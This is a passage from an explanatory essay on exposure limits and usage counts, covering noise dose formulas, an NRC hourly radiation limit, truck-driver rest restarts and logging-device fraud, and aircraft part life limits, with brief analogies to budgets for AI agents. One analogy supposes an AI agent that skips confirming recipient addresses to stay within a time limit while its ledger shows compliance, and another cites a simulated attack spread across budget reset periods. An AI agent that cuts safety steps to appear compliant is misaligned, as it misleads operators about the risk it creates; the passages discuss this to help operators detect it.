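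Radiation can cause some harm that builds up gradually and some that depends on how quickly the dose is received. The NRC explains that spreading out a dose reduces the risk of direct tissue damage, because the body can heal some of the injury in the meantime. The linear model of cancer risk, by contrast, gives a regulator little reason to limit peaks.

### How noise rules trade loudness against time

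Noise rules also use a daily total, but they must specify how much less time a worker may spend in louder noise. Sound levels are measured in dBA, a decibel scale adjusted for human hearing. An increase of 3 decibels doubles the sound energy that reaches the ear each second, and an increase of 10 multiplies it by ten.

OSHA allows eight hours at 90 dBA and halves the time for every 5 decibels above that. This step is called the exchange rate. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency that recommends limits but doesn't enforce them, starts at 85 dBA and halves the time for every 3 decibels. AIHA's *Allowable Exposure Time*, from an association of workplace health specialists, gives OSHA's formula for the permitted hours T at a sound level L, and AIHA gives the NIOSH version on a companion page:

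OSHA: T = 8 ÷ 2^((L − 90)/5)

NIOSH: T = 8 ÷ 2^((L − 85)/3)

An employer finds the day's dose by dividing the time spent at each noise level by the time permitted at that level and adding the fractions. Suppose a worker spends two hours at 95 dBA, four at 90 dBA, and the rest of the day somewhere quiet.

| Exposure | Time OSHA permits | Share of OSHA dose | Time NIOSH recommends | Share of NIOSH dose |
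|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours at 95 dBA | 4 hours | 50% | 48 minutes | 252% |
| 4 hours at 90 dBA | 8 hours | 50% | 2 hours 31 minutes | 159% |
| Total | | 100% | | 411% |

The day's exposure is legal because, under eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure*, it exceeds the limit only when the fractions add up to more than 1. But by the NIOSH method, the worker has received about four times the recommended dose.

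Both differences between the methods contribute to this gap. If OSHA kept its 5-decibel exchange rate but started at 85 dBA, the dose would be 200%. If it kept 90 dBA but switched to a 3-decibel rate, the dose would be 129%. The two changes together have a larger effect because lowering the starting point puts both sounds further above it, where the exchange rate matters more.

OSHA and NIOSH disagree much more about short, loud noise. Fifteen minutes at 115 dBA is 100% of the OSHA dose but 3,200% of the NIOSH dose, since NIOSH would allow only 28 seconds. ISHN's *Understanding noise exposure limits* calls the 3-decibel rate the equal-energy rule because it assigns the same dose to equal amounts of sound energy. Under OSHA's rate, those 15 minutes count the same as eight hours at 90 dBA, although they deliver about ten times the energy.

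OSHA's 5-decibel rate is a poor way to account for the ear's recovery during pauses in noise. Its defenders usually argue that loud noise at work tends to be intermittent, so the ear can partly recover. That is a reasonable argument for giving credit for pauses, but OSHA's formula gives the same credit to a worker whose noise exposure has no pauses.

The exchange rate also affects how much protection a separate peak limit must add. OSHA's formula alone would allow almost two minutes at 130 dBA, while the NIOSH formula would allow less than a second. OSHA's table of permitted exposures stops at 115 dBA, for a quarter of an hour or less, and its rule says impact noise, such as a hammer blow, should not exceed a peak of 140 decibels. NIOSH also has a ceiling, of 140 dBA. Even a strict exchange rate can't replace a ceiling for impacts, because a very loud impact can injure the inner ear in a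 few thousandths of a second while adding little to the day's total sound energy.

### Shifts longer than eight hours

A longer shift increases the exposure and shortens the recovery time. ISHN points out that the NIOSH noise limit assumes workers spend the other 16 hours of the day, and their weekends, in quieter conditions. A 12-hour shift leaves only 12 hours for recovery, and any time the worker spends in a loud bar reduces that further.

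The simplest adjustment keeps the daily total constant. For lead, OSHA divides 400 by the number of hours worked to get the limit on average airborne exposure in micrograms per cubic metre. The limit is 50 for an eight-hour day and about 33 for a 12-hour day.

Brief and Scala proposed a stricter method in 1975, which also accounts for lost recovery time. For a shift of h hours, they multiply the usual limit by:

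(8 ÷ h) × ((24 − h) ÷ 16)

For a 12-hour shift, the multiplier is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so a limit of 100 ppm becomes 50 ppm, and the daily total falls from 800 to 600 ppm-hours. This method makes most sense for chemicals that the body partly clears overnight. For a gas that irritates immediately, the ceiling already applies at every moment, so it doesn't need to change for a longer shift.

For noise, the exchange rate adjusts the limit for longer shifts. OSHA requires employers to offer hearing tests and protection to workers who receive at least 50% of the allowed daily dose. Workers reach that level in an eight-hour shift at 85 dBA. In a 12-hour shift, they reach it at about 82 dBA, according to a table in the eCFR that covers quieter sounds. The calculation accounts for the extra hours of exposure but not for the shorter recovery time between shifts.

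### When a total is enough

Regulators need a peak limit when harm depends on the rate of exposure, as it does with chlorine and hammer blows. They also need one when harm may occur before anyone can read the total. If a worker wears an air sampler that a laboratory analyses a week later, the result comes too late for them to leave the room.

In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC argued that one of its own peak limits meets neither condition. That limit currently caps the dose a person may get from a licensed site's external radiation at 2 mrem in any one hour, in areas where the site doesn't control access. Members of the public also have an annual limit of 100 mrem, which someone receiving 2 mrem every hour would reach in 50 hours. The NRC would delete the hourly limit and keep the annual one.

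The agency reasons that a person could receive the full 100 mrem instantly with minimal effect on safety. A source that strong would soon cause a breach of the annual limit, which the site would have to correct. Sites could still use hourly limits voluntarily, for example to investigate abnormal conditions.

The NRC is right that the dose rate matters little at 100 mrem. The NRC's risk figure implies that this dose adds about 0.005 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer. The dose is also one five-hundredth of the dose at which the ICRP expects damage to the lens of the eye.

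The argument is weaker where it relies on the annual total, because sites generally calculate doses to the public from assumptions about where people go and how long they stay. Suppose a spot just outside a fence receives 10 mrem an hour. If the site assumes nobody spends more than eight hours a year there, it calculates a dose of 80 mrem, which is within the annual limit. Someone who eats lunch there for half an hour on 250 days a year would actually receive 1,250 mrem.

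An inspector with a radiation meter could find the problem in a single visit under the hourly limit, but under the annual limit alone would also have to show that the site's assumption was wrong. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) makes this case for keeping the hourly limit. The group, which draws on former EPA staff, notes that inspectors can measure the hourly dose directly and independently. It says that relying more on models and assumptions conflicts with the NRC's stated preference for objective rules. It also asks the NRC to calculate the savings from deleting the hourly limit separately from those of the whole proposal.

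Other changes in the proposal would make the annual limit a less reliable substitute. The NRC would let any site apply for a higher public limit and would remove the current cap of 500 mrem a year, although it would review each application. It would also extend its five-year reporting test to unplanned overexposures of the public, so it might learn later than it does now of a breach that is supposed to prompt a correction.

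The Environmental Protection Network has the better argument on enforcement, even though the hourly limit prevents little harm directly. The NRC could keep 2 mrem in an hour as a trigger for inspection instead of a limit. The operator of a site with a higher reading would then have to prove how long people spend there.

Delay creates the same need for a peak limit in an AI action budget. The most that a group of agents can lose before anyone notices is their maximum rate of loss multiplied by the time between checks. If purchasing agents can lose $50,000 an hour and staff check once a day, the loss could reach $1.2 million. An operator who will tolerate $250,000 must either check every five hours or limit losses to about $10,400 an hour. A ledger that reserves each charge in advance avoids this delay, but an hourly cap on purchases can still limit the damage if the charges are too low.

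## When may rest reset the count?

Rules on workplace noise and chemicals assume that workers recover between shifts but don't count that recovery, whereas the US hours-of-service rules for truck drivers do. A night's rest renews a driver's daily hours, and a long enough break resets the weekly total to zero.

### One driver's week

After 10 hours off duty, a truck driver may drive for up to 11 hours, all within 14 hours of coming on duty. Meals and delays don't pause the 14-hour window. The weekly limit is 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 hours in 8 days if the carrier runs trucks every day of the week. According to CustomsMobile's *Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles*, which reproduces the regulation, the limits apply no matter how many carriers use the driver.

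Suppose a driver on the 70-hour limit starts work at 6 am each day.

| Day | Driving | Other duty | Total since Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 hours | 3 hours | 13 hours |
| Tuesday | 11 hours | 2 hours | 26 hours |
| Wednesday | 8 hours | 6 hours | 40 hours |
| Thursday | 11 hours | 1 hour | 52 hours |
| Friday | 10 hours | 2 hours | 64 hours |
| Saturday | 5 hours | 1 hour | 70 hours |

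On Wednesday the driver waited so long at a warehouse that the 14-hour window closed with three hours of driving unused. At noon on Saturday the driver reached 70 hours and had to stop driving.

If the driver waits, the eight-day window moves forward and old days drop out of it. On Tuesday the driver regains only the 13 hours worked on the first Monday. But under the rule in FindLaw's *Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles*, 34 consecutive hours off duty reset the count. That break would end at 10 pm on Sunday, and the driver would have all 70 hours again.

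With the restart, a driver could average about 82 hours on duty a week, rather than about 61 (70 × 7/8). The driver could work five 14-hour shifts, take 34 hours off and begin again exactly six days after the first shift started.

### What sleep repairs

A restart makes sense for truckers because hours on duty are a proxy for fatigue, which fades with sleep. In FMCSA's *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Restart Study* (2017), drivers slept about 6.5 hours in every 24 during their working periods and at least 8.3 hours during restarts, probably to make up for lost sleep. The agency's summary, *Commercial Motor Vehicle (CMV) Driver Restart Study Frequently Asked Questions* (2017), reports evidence that restarts helped drivers recover from fatigue.

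Resetting the count to zero assumes a full recovery, which is harder to defend. In 2003 Gregory Belenky and colleagues limited volunteers' time in bed for a week, then gave them three nights of eight hours. Those restricted to seven hours or less still hadn't returned to their normal performance. *TechBrief Investigation into motor carrier practices* calls the scientific evidence for the 34-hour rule limited.

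Whether a break is enough also depends on the time of day people work. Hans Van Dongen, Belenky and Bryan Vila reported in 2011 that a 34-hour break worked for volunteers on a daytime schedule but not for those on a night schedule. People who work nights tend to switch back to sleeping at night during a break, then have to return to sleeping by day when they go back to work.

No amount of rest would justify resetting the count of a worker's radiation exposure, because the risk from earlier doses remains. If a 34-hour break restored the full annual allowance, a worker could receive 50 mSv every week.

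An AI operator can apply the same test to a budget. A server overloaded by an agent's requests recovers once the requests stop, so a limit on requests can safely restart every minute. But leaked records stay leaked, however long the agent is idle. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, resets that ignored this difference let most of an attack through when the attacker spread it over several reset periods. A supervisor who reviews the agent's work may grant it more authority, but should still count the earlier losses.

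### The two-night rule of 2013

FMCSA tightened the restart in July 2013. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the break had to include two periods from 1 am to 5 am and begin at least 168 hours after the previous one began. The agency wanted to reduce very long working weeks, which it linked to fatigue-related crashes and long-term health problems.

The driver in the table would have had to rest until 5 am on Monday, a break of 41 hours. Someone who finished at 7 pm on Saturday would still have needed only 34 hours, because that break already covered both nights. But a night driver who finished at 6 am on Saturday would have needed 47 hours. The once-a-week condition cut the highest possible weekly average from about 82 hours to 70.

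Carriers and drivers objected that the rule sent trucks back onto the road at 5 am, just before the morning rush hour, and that FMCSA had little scientific evidence for it. Overdrive's *34-hour restart study affirms less restrictive hours of service, buries 2013 regs* reports that Congress responded in December 2014 by halting the restrictions and ordering a study. FMCSA could revive the restrictions only if it showed that they had a greater net benefit than the old rule for operations, safety, health and fatigue.

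Researchers followed 235 drivers for up to five months in 2015 as they worked their normal schedules. Cameras recorded crashes, near-crashes and events such as hard braking. Wristbands tracked sleep, and drivers took a three-minute reaction test on a phone several times a day. The analysis covered 3,287 restarts.

| Average result | Restarts with 1 night | 2 nights | More than 2 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
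| Work per 24 hours in duty periods | 10.20 hours | 10.11 hours | 9.98 hours |
| Safety-critical events per 100 hours of driving | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Lapses per reaction test in duty periods | 2.97 | 2.90 | 3.08 |
| Sleep per 24 hours in duty periods | 6.48 hours | 6.59 hours | 6.59 hours |
| Sleep per 24 hours in restarts | 8.86 hours | 8.83 hours | 8.32 hours |

The rate of safety-critical events did not differ significantly between the groups. Leaving at least 168 hours between restarts also made no clear difference. Jones reports in *Trucking wins FMCSA drops 2013 restart provisions* that the researchers called the small number of effects "unexpected". Drivers rated their sleep slightly better in two-night restarts, but these ratings were unrelated to their alertness back at work. FMCSA concluded that the study had not shown a greater net benefit, and the old restart rule stayed in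 force.

The study is reasonable evidence that a second night changes little for drivers on ordinary schedules, but much weaker evidence about the longest weeks. The researchers couldn't assign drivers to schedules at random, and tired drivers may have chosen longer breaks. The drivers' recorded totals also average only about 37 hours of driving a week, or roughly 46 hours on duty, and the once-a-week condition could affect only drivers who worked far more than that. Because Congress put the burden of proof on the stricter rule, a finding of no difference was enough to defeat it.

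### More flexible hours

FMCSA is considering whether drivers can recover in shorter periods of rest. Drivers may currently split their daily 10 hours off duty into two periods, if one includes at least seven hours in the truck's sleeper berth and the other lasts at least two hours. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) describes a trial in which participants could divide the 10 hours however they like, as long as they spend at least five consecutive hours in the berth. A separate trial would let drivers pause the 14-hour window, which could have saved the driver in the table some of the driving time lost on Wednesday.

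Nine drivers from three carriers tested the sleeper-berth scheme for six weeks in the spring of 2026. FMCSA used the test to check its procedures. The test could not have shown whether the scheme was safe, because nine drivers with the hours and event rate of the restart study would have only about seven safety-critical events in six weeks. *Rethinking the clock* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that in October the agency published its plans for collecting data in both trials. The full programmes should start in 2027.

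The government has relaxed the limits on fuel haulers' working hours with less preparation. On 16 September 2026, with diesel at a record price, it issued a 90-day waiver that lets them work up to 16 hours in any 24 (Shepardson, 2026, *US temporarily eases curb on working hours for fuel truck drivers*). NewsRadio WFLA's *Trump Administration Eases Truckers' Driving Hours Amid Fuel Crisis* (2026) lists the conditions. Drivers must take a break of at least six hours in a sleeper berth, or eight hours if the truck has no berth. Carriers must give a driver who needs immediate rest at least 10 consecutive hours off, and must report any crash within two business days. The waiver expires on 16 December.

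The crash reports are a poor test of fatigue, although they may reveal a serious problem. Crashes are rare, and many drivers could work dangerously tired for 90 days without crashing.

### From paper logs to engine data

All these limits depend on an honest record of hours. For decades drivers kept that record on paper, drawing a line across a 24-hour grid to show when they were driving, doing other work, off duty or in the sleeper berth. A driver could record a 13-hour drive as 11 hours, or keep a second logbook to show inspectors. An inspector who suspected this had to compare the log with fuel receipts and toll records. Levinson notes in *‘Data Driven’ Review*, a review of Karen Levy's book *Data Driven*, that truckers, their employers and their customers have evaded the federal limits since they began in 1937.

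Under a change Congress ordered in 2012, most long-distance trucks have needed an electronic logging device (ELD) since 18 December 2017. The ELD connects to the engine and records when it is running, when the truck is moving and how far it goes. It starts recording driving time automatically once the truck reaches about 5 miles per hour. Carriers that already had older automatic recorders could keep them until December 2019.

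Engine data doesn't show what a driver does while the truck is parked. Drivers choose whether to log that time as work or rest, so two hours of loading can be recorded as time off and never count towards the weekly limit. Some drivers don't need an electronic logging device (ELD), including those whose trucks predate the 2000 model year. Washington State Patrol's *CFR 395 HOS Overview* (2021) describes another exemption, from daily logs, for drivers who stay within 150 air miles of their base and finish there within 14 hours.

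At a roadside inspection, the driver transfers the ELD's records to the officer, who checks them against the limits. If the driver is over a limit, the officer can issue an out-of-service order, which forbids driving until the driver has rested long enough to comply. The order suits a limit on fatigue well because the rest removes the danger as well as punishing the violation. Violations also lower the carrier's safety scores, which can raise its insurance premiums and lose it customers.

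### Devices that falsify the record

An ELD is harder to falsify than a paper log, but its maker can build in a way to falsify it. On 12 November 2026 FMCSA removed 133 devices from its register, the most it has ever removed at once. It had revoked 121 of them, and the providers withdrew the other 12. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports the agency's allegations that some providers ran a support line that carriers could call to erase driving time and create false rest periods while the truck was on the road, and that others uploaded false logs during inspections.

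Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles per hour. A provider can shorten the recorded driving time but can't easily hide the distance, because the truck arrives somewhere else. If a driver covers 520 miles in eight hours and the log shows four, the implied speed doubles from 65 to 130 miles per hour. An inspector can catch this by comparing the recorded hours with the distance, which the provider didn't alter.

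Makers of electronic logging devices (ELDs) certify their own products, which is a serious weakness when their customers may want a device that cheats. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports in *Securing Our Roads* (2026) that it introduced stricter vetting in December 2025. The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, wants to go further, with independent certification, better fraud detection and closer oversight of providers (Lockridge, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*, 2026).

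Wilkens (2026) warns in *Uncovering the ELD Software Security Gaps* that dozens of registered devices may run on the same software, so a fault or hidden editing tool could survive under another brand after a device is removed from the register. FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) reports that carriers also have 60 days to replace a revoked device. After that, officers can place drivers who still use one out of service.

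### Better compliance, but no fewer crashes

The government expected ELDs to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested whether the requirement had worked, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared smaller carriers, most of which had waited until they had to install the devices, with eight large carriers that had installed them years earlier. The large carriers served as the control group because the requirement changed little for them.

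Compliance with the hours limits clearly improved. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the worst hours violations fell by roughly 36% soon after the requirement began, and by more than 50% once strict enforcement started in April 2018. University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that hours violations fell by 43% among carriers with a single truck, but their violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%.

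Crashes did not fall. They rose 11.6% for independent owner-operators and 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks, according to the researchers' news release, as quoted by CDLLife.

Scott said in FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* that drivers had lost productive time and were trying to work faster. Many are paid by the mile. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 miles per hour would have to average about 65 to cover the same distance in the legal 11. The researchers call this offence displacement, a criminology term for a shift from a monitored offence to a less closely monitored one.

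The evidence for displacement is good but not conclusive, because the comparison assumes that small carriers would otherwise have followed the same trend as the eight large ones. Freight demand was strong in 2018, and small carriers may have taken on more work because of it, which would raise their crash numbers whatever device they used. The fall in hours violations is less open to this objection, because it was large and came soon after enforcement began.

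Earlier research had been more favourable. Cantor, Corsi and Grimm found in 2009 that carriers with more electronic logs had fewer hours violations and fewer crashes. But those carriers had chosen to install the devices, and carriers that volunteer for monitoring are probably careful in other ways. *Why Enforcement Matters* (Teoh, 2025) describes a study that compared trucks involved in crashes with a control sample and found that rule violations were associated with a higher risk of crashing. This supports enforcing safety rules in general, but it doesn't test whether ELDs reduce crashes.

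The government hasn't settled the question either. FreightWaves' *DOT: 'Confounding factors' hindering safety analysis of ELD mandate* describes a report to Congress in which the Department of Transportation found that the share of driver inspections with an hours violation fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.77% in December 2021. The department could not separate the mandate's effect on safety from the effects of the pandemic exemptions, the new hours rules of 2020 and a new drug-testing database. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023.

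National crash totals won't resolve it. Overdrive's *New truck crash stats show safety improved* reports that deaths in crashes involving large trucks fell from 5,959 in 2022 to 5,340 in 2024. The 26 lives a year that the government expected to save are about 0.5% of the 2024 total, far less than the usual year-to-year change.

If displacement is real, regulators could limit speed as well as hours. The U.S. government has instead withdrawn a proposal to require speed limiters on heavy vehicles, on the grounds that trucks moving slower than the surrounding traffic are a hazard, according to the Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026). That hazard is real, but the decision leaves drivers with a reason to hurry, because their limited hours are strictly measured.

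AI agents under a tight budget could shift risk in a similar way. If an agent stopped confirming recipients' addresses to meet a strict time limit, for example, the time ledger would show compliance while misdirected messages increased. To detect this, the operator would have to count misdirected messages separately, before and after tightening the limit, and compare the counts with those for agents whose limit had not changed.

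## When must an aircraft part be retired?

An aircraft part's usage count never restarts, because time on the ground doesn't reverse metal fatigue the way sleep restores a tired driver. The operator has to find the damage or replace the part before it breaks.

A fatigue crack often starts at a rivet hole, a scratch or a flaw in the metal, and later loads lengthen it a little at a time. Eventually too little intact metal remains, and the part breaks under a load it has already carried thousands of times.

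For many aircraft parts, the largest loads come once per flight. Air pressure stretches the cabin's skin during the climb, and the skin relaxes during the descent. An engine disk, the heavy wheel that holds a ring of blades, resists an enormous outward pull whenever the engine speeds up. Hours of steady cruising add much less damage, so engineers count flight cycles for these parts.

Flights and flying hours can give very different measures of an aircraft's wear. The Boeing 737 that flew as Aloha Airlines flight 243 in 1988 had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, or one every 24 minutes of flying, according to MiGFlug's *Aloha 243*. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, lists 21,043 flights in about 92,992 hours for the freighter that flew as UPS flight 2976 in 2025. The UPS aircraft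 had flown nearly three times as many hours as the Aloha aircraft but made less than a quarter as many flights, and investigators found fatigue cracks in both.

### Scrap the part or look for the crack

Under the "safe life" approach, engineers work out how many flights a part can make before a crack is likely to start, and apply a safety factor. The operator must scrap the part when it reaches the resulting limit, whatever its condition. Under "damage tolerance", engineers assume the part already has a crack, calculate how fast it would grow, and schedule inspections so that mechanics find it before the part fails.

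Suppose a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from the smallest size a mechanic can detect to the size at which the part breaks. Inspections every 4,000 flights give mechanics three chances to find it. If each inspection misses 10% of such cracks, all three will miss 0.1% of them, provided the misses are independent. They may not be, since if one mechanic misses a crack because another part hides it, the next mechanic probably will too.

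Safe life wastes good parts, because most would have lasted much longer. Damage tolerance avoids this waste, but it only works if cracks grow slowly and mechanics can reach them. Engine disks are poor candidates for damage tolerance because they sit deep inside the engine, and a bursting disk can throw fragments through the casing.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore requires safe life limits for disks. Under the FAA's *Guidance Material for Aircraft Engine Life-Limited Parts Requirements* (2009), manufacturers also assess damage tolerance, but they can't use that assessment to justify keeping a disk past its limit or returning a cracked one to service. The rules are looser for pressurised engine casings, which don't rotate. A casing may stay in use for part of the time a crack would take to grow, if it undergoes mandatory inspections.

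### How a disk gets its limit

The regulation for these parts is section 33.70 of the federal aviation rules, reproduced in the FAA's *Engine life-limited parts* (2007). It requires a maximum number of flight cycles for each major engine part whose failure is likely to be hazardous. The FAA's guidance describes how a manufacturer can reach that number for a disk:

1. Describe a typical flight from start-up to shutdown, including the engine power at each stage.
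2. Calculate the temperatures and stresses that this flight creates in the disk, especially around holes and slots, where stress concentrates.
3. Use fatigue tests on samples or whole parts to estimate how many such flights the metal can survive before a crack starts.
4. Allow for variation between disks by choosing a count at which only 1 in 1,000, or alternatively 1 in 740, would have a crack about 0.03 inches long.
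5. Submit the result to the FAA, which may reduce it by a safety factor that reflects its assessment of the manufacturer's methods and experience.

The final figure is the approved life, at which the operator must retire the disk.

For example, suppose tests suggest that half of all disks of one design would have a crack by 60,000 flights. Suppose also that the weakest 1 in 740 would have one by a third of that count:

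60,000 ÷ 3 = 20,000 flights

If the FAA applies a safety factor of 1.25, the approved life is:

20,000 ÷ 1.25 = 16,000 flights

An airline that uses the disk for five flights a day must scrap it after almost nine years. By then, a typical disk has made only 27% of the flights it could make before cracking. The airline gives up the other 73% because it can't tell which disks are weak.

A 5% error in the stress calculation can use up this whole safety factor, because fatigue life falls steeply as stress rises. If life falls with the fifth power of stress, an extra 5% of stress divides it by 1.05⁵, or about 1.28. That reduces the 20,000 flights to about 15,700, which is below the approved life.

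The extra stress may come from a change to a different part. The AIA, an aerospace trade association, calls components that affect the loads or conditions on a life-limited part "influencing parts". The FAA's examples include a heavier blade and a change to the flow of cooling air. A repair shop could therefore invalidate a disk's limit by fitting heavier blades.

For this reason, section 33.70 also requires plans for manufacturing and maintenance, so that each disk still matches the one the engineers analysed. The manufacturer must also keep checking the analysis. It compares actual flights with the predicted ones, since a new owner, for instance, may fly the aircraft differently. It examines retired disks too, because their condition can show whether the original estimate was too generous.

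Some flights count as more than one cycle toward a part's life limit. If an engine fails and the crew run another at a special emergency power rating, the FAA allows the manufacturer to add a fixed number of cycles to the affected parts' totals. An AI action budget could likewise allow an agent's emergency actions but deduct more from the budget for them.

### When small cracks join up

On 28 April 1988, about 18 feet of the cabin's upper structure tore off Aloha flight 243. The decompression swept a flight attendant overboard and seriously injured eight other people, according to the NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*. The crew landed on Maui. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* says a passenger later reported seeing a crack in the fuselage while boarding, but had not told the crew.

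*Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes* explains that the aircraft's structure should have stopped any tear within about 40 inches, but the design did not account for many small cracks at neighbouring rivet holes. Sound metal between the holes can stop a single crack. If most of the holes are cracked, the cracks can join quickly and leave little metal to stop the tear. Inspections timed to find one long crack may miss all of the small ones.

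The NTSB blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage. *B732, en-route, Maui Hawaii, 1988* quotes the board's finding that the airline had enough information to act. Aloha's aircraft were accumulating flights faster than any other operator's 737s, and the airline had already found a 7.5-inch crack. Better inspections might well have prevented the accident, but the programme also needed a point at which it stopped relying on inspections designed for single cracks.

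The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) rule introduced a requirement for manufacturers to set a "limit of validity" for the whole airframe, up to which their engineering data support the maintenance programme. AIN's *FAA issues final transport category fatigue rule* (2010) reports that an airliner that reaches this limit can no longer fly, although anyone may apply to extend it. The rule also covers existing airliners with a maximum take-off weight above 75,000 pounds. According to AeroSafety World (2011), manufacturers had up to five years to develop their programmes, and operators had up to six more to adopt them.

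An airframe's limit of validity is the point up to which evidence supports its safety, which may be well before the airframe would fail. That makes it a useful precedent for Osogami's proposed limit on consecutive AI actions, which regulators would raise only as evidence accumulated from shorter sequences. Extending the limit for an old airliner requires evidence about that type of structure, and a good record on a different type would not be enough.

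### Defects from the factory

On 19 July 1989, a fan disk that had not reached its life limit burst in the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10. The aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 111 people, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Aircraft Engine Standards for Engine Life-Limited Parts* (2007). The disk had contained a defect since its titanium was melted during manufacture.

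A safe life limit is based on how many flights sound metal can make before a crack starts. A disk with a defect may not have that crack-free period. The FAA tells engineers to treat such a defect as a growing crack from the first flight, unless they have good evidence otherwise. If one of the disks in the example had a defect that would grow to a dangerous size in 5,000 flights, the disk could burst with 11,000 flights left on its approved life.

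After United 232, another defective disk failed in 1996, on an MD-88 at Pensacola, Florida. A fatigue crack had started in metal damaged during manufacturing. By 2007, according to industry data, manufacturing defects accounted for about 40% of recent cracks and failures in engine rotors. The accidents were rare. From 1984 to 1989, defects in material, manufacturing and maintenance caused engines to throw out fragments about 1.2 times per 10 million flights. Retiring sound disks earlier would have been an expensive way to protect against the few defective ones.

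After Sioux City, the NTSB asked the FAA to require damage tolerance assessments for such parts. The FAA did so 18 years after the crash, in section 33.70. Where the data exist, manufacturers now estimate how often defects of each size occur, how quickly they would grow, and how likely an inspection is to find them. Where the data don't exist, the FAA suggests a simpler check that a small surface crack in a disk would take at least 3,000 flights to cause failure, or half the disk's certified life if that is less.

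If the estimated risk is too high, the manufacturer can improve the metal, add inspections or lower the life limit. Pratt & Whitney lowered the limits for some parts after disclosing in 2023 that contaminated metal powder could make engine disks on the Airbus A320neo crack early. The FAA's 2009 guidance had already listed ceramic particles in powdered metal as an example of a defect.

Lowering the limit can immediately put a part over it. If the approved life in the example fell from 16,000 flights to 7,000, a disk with 9,000 flights would go from having 7,000 left to being 2,000 over. Applying the new limit only to suspect disks would let the airline keep using the sound ones, but it would have to know which batch of metal each disk came from.

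### The engine mount of UPS flight 2976

On 4 November 2025, the left engine tore away from a UPS MD-11 freighter as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The engine hung from a pylon, and two metal lugs helped attach the pylon to the wing. The NTSB found fatigue cracks in both lugs. The lugs were not due for a special detailed inspection until the aircraft had made 29,200 flights, and it had made 21,043.

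The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* (January 2026) reported that a bearing inside the lugs had also cracked. Fatigue cracks ran all the way around a groove in its outer ring, which had split in two. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) explains that a damaged ring could change how the lugs shared the load. Boeing, which had taken over the MD-11's original manufacturer, had concluded that a broken bearing would not make the joint fail, and believed that if one lug broke, the other would hold.

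The detailed inspection was originally due at 19,900 flights. Boeing applied to postpone it, along with the inspections of many other parts, using a fatigue calculation from the aircraft's original certification. Newsday (2026) reports that the change let airlines combine major maintenance tasks and keep aircraft out of service for less time. The FAA approved the change after a month's review without asking for more information.

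By then, operators had found several broken bearings. AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* lists five cases from 2002 to 2009, found after 6,058 to 13,650 flights. In the case with the fewest flights, mechanics also found a cracked lug.

Under the original schedule, mechanics would have inspected the lugs before the crash and might have prevented it. But the inspection could have taken place more than 1,100 flights earlier, when the lugs may not have had detectable cracks. The original threshold was also more than three times the number of flights at which mechanics had found the first cracked lug. More fundamentally, the calculation assumed an intact bearing. Once the bearing broke, the lugs carried loads that the calculation did not cover, so the number of flights no longer reliably indicated their condition.

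After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken bearing rings on three. The NTSB's investigation also found ten earlier failures in service. Operators had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both, and one to neither. Boeing's service letters had said the bearing failures did not threaten flight safety. UPS gave this as its reason for not requiring closer inspections, according to *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (Funk, 2026).

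An FAA witness told the NTSB's May 2026 hearing that the bearing should have had the same safety classification as the lugs (AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*). Boeing has since designed a bearing with a life limit of 4,000 flights (Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections*). MD-11s may fly again with new bearings and more frequent inspections, although UPS has retired its own. Funk reported in July that the NTSB might not publish its final report until late 2026 or early 2027.

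The new limit is about two-thirds of the lowest count at which mechanics had found a broken bearing. That is a sensible precaution, but a few known failures can't show how early the weakest bearing in 1,000 would break. The new design also removes the groove where the cracks started, so the old failures are only indirect evidence of how long the new bearing will last.

A life limit protects a part only if the assumptions behind the limit hold, including assumptions about how the part was made and what happens to the parts around it. AI budgets based on past runs have the same weakness. For example, the access-control system in *RATION* limits tool calls based on earlier runs of similar tasks. If an operator switches to a model that changes ten records per call instead of one, a limit of 40 calls will allow 400 changes instead of 40. The operator should suspend the old limit whenever the model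 or its tools change, and set a new one from fresh tests.

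## How does the record of past use follow a part or a worker?

A life limit on an engine disk works only if whoever holds the disk knows how many flights it has made. A disk may pass through several engines, airlines and repair shops. If each new owner could start the count at zero, a disk with a limit of 16,000 flights could make 16,000 flights under every owner. The same problem arises when radiation workers move between employers.

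### One disk, several engines

Manufacturers must mark each life-limited part with a serial number, so that a record refers to one particular part. According to *Guidance Material and Best Practices for Life-Limited Parts (LLPs) Traceability* (2020), from the airlines' trade association IATA, operators log the date, the engine and aircraft involved, and the part's current count each time they install or remove it.

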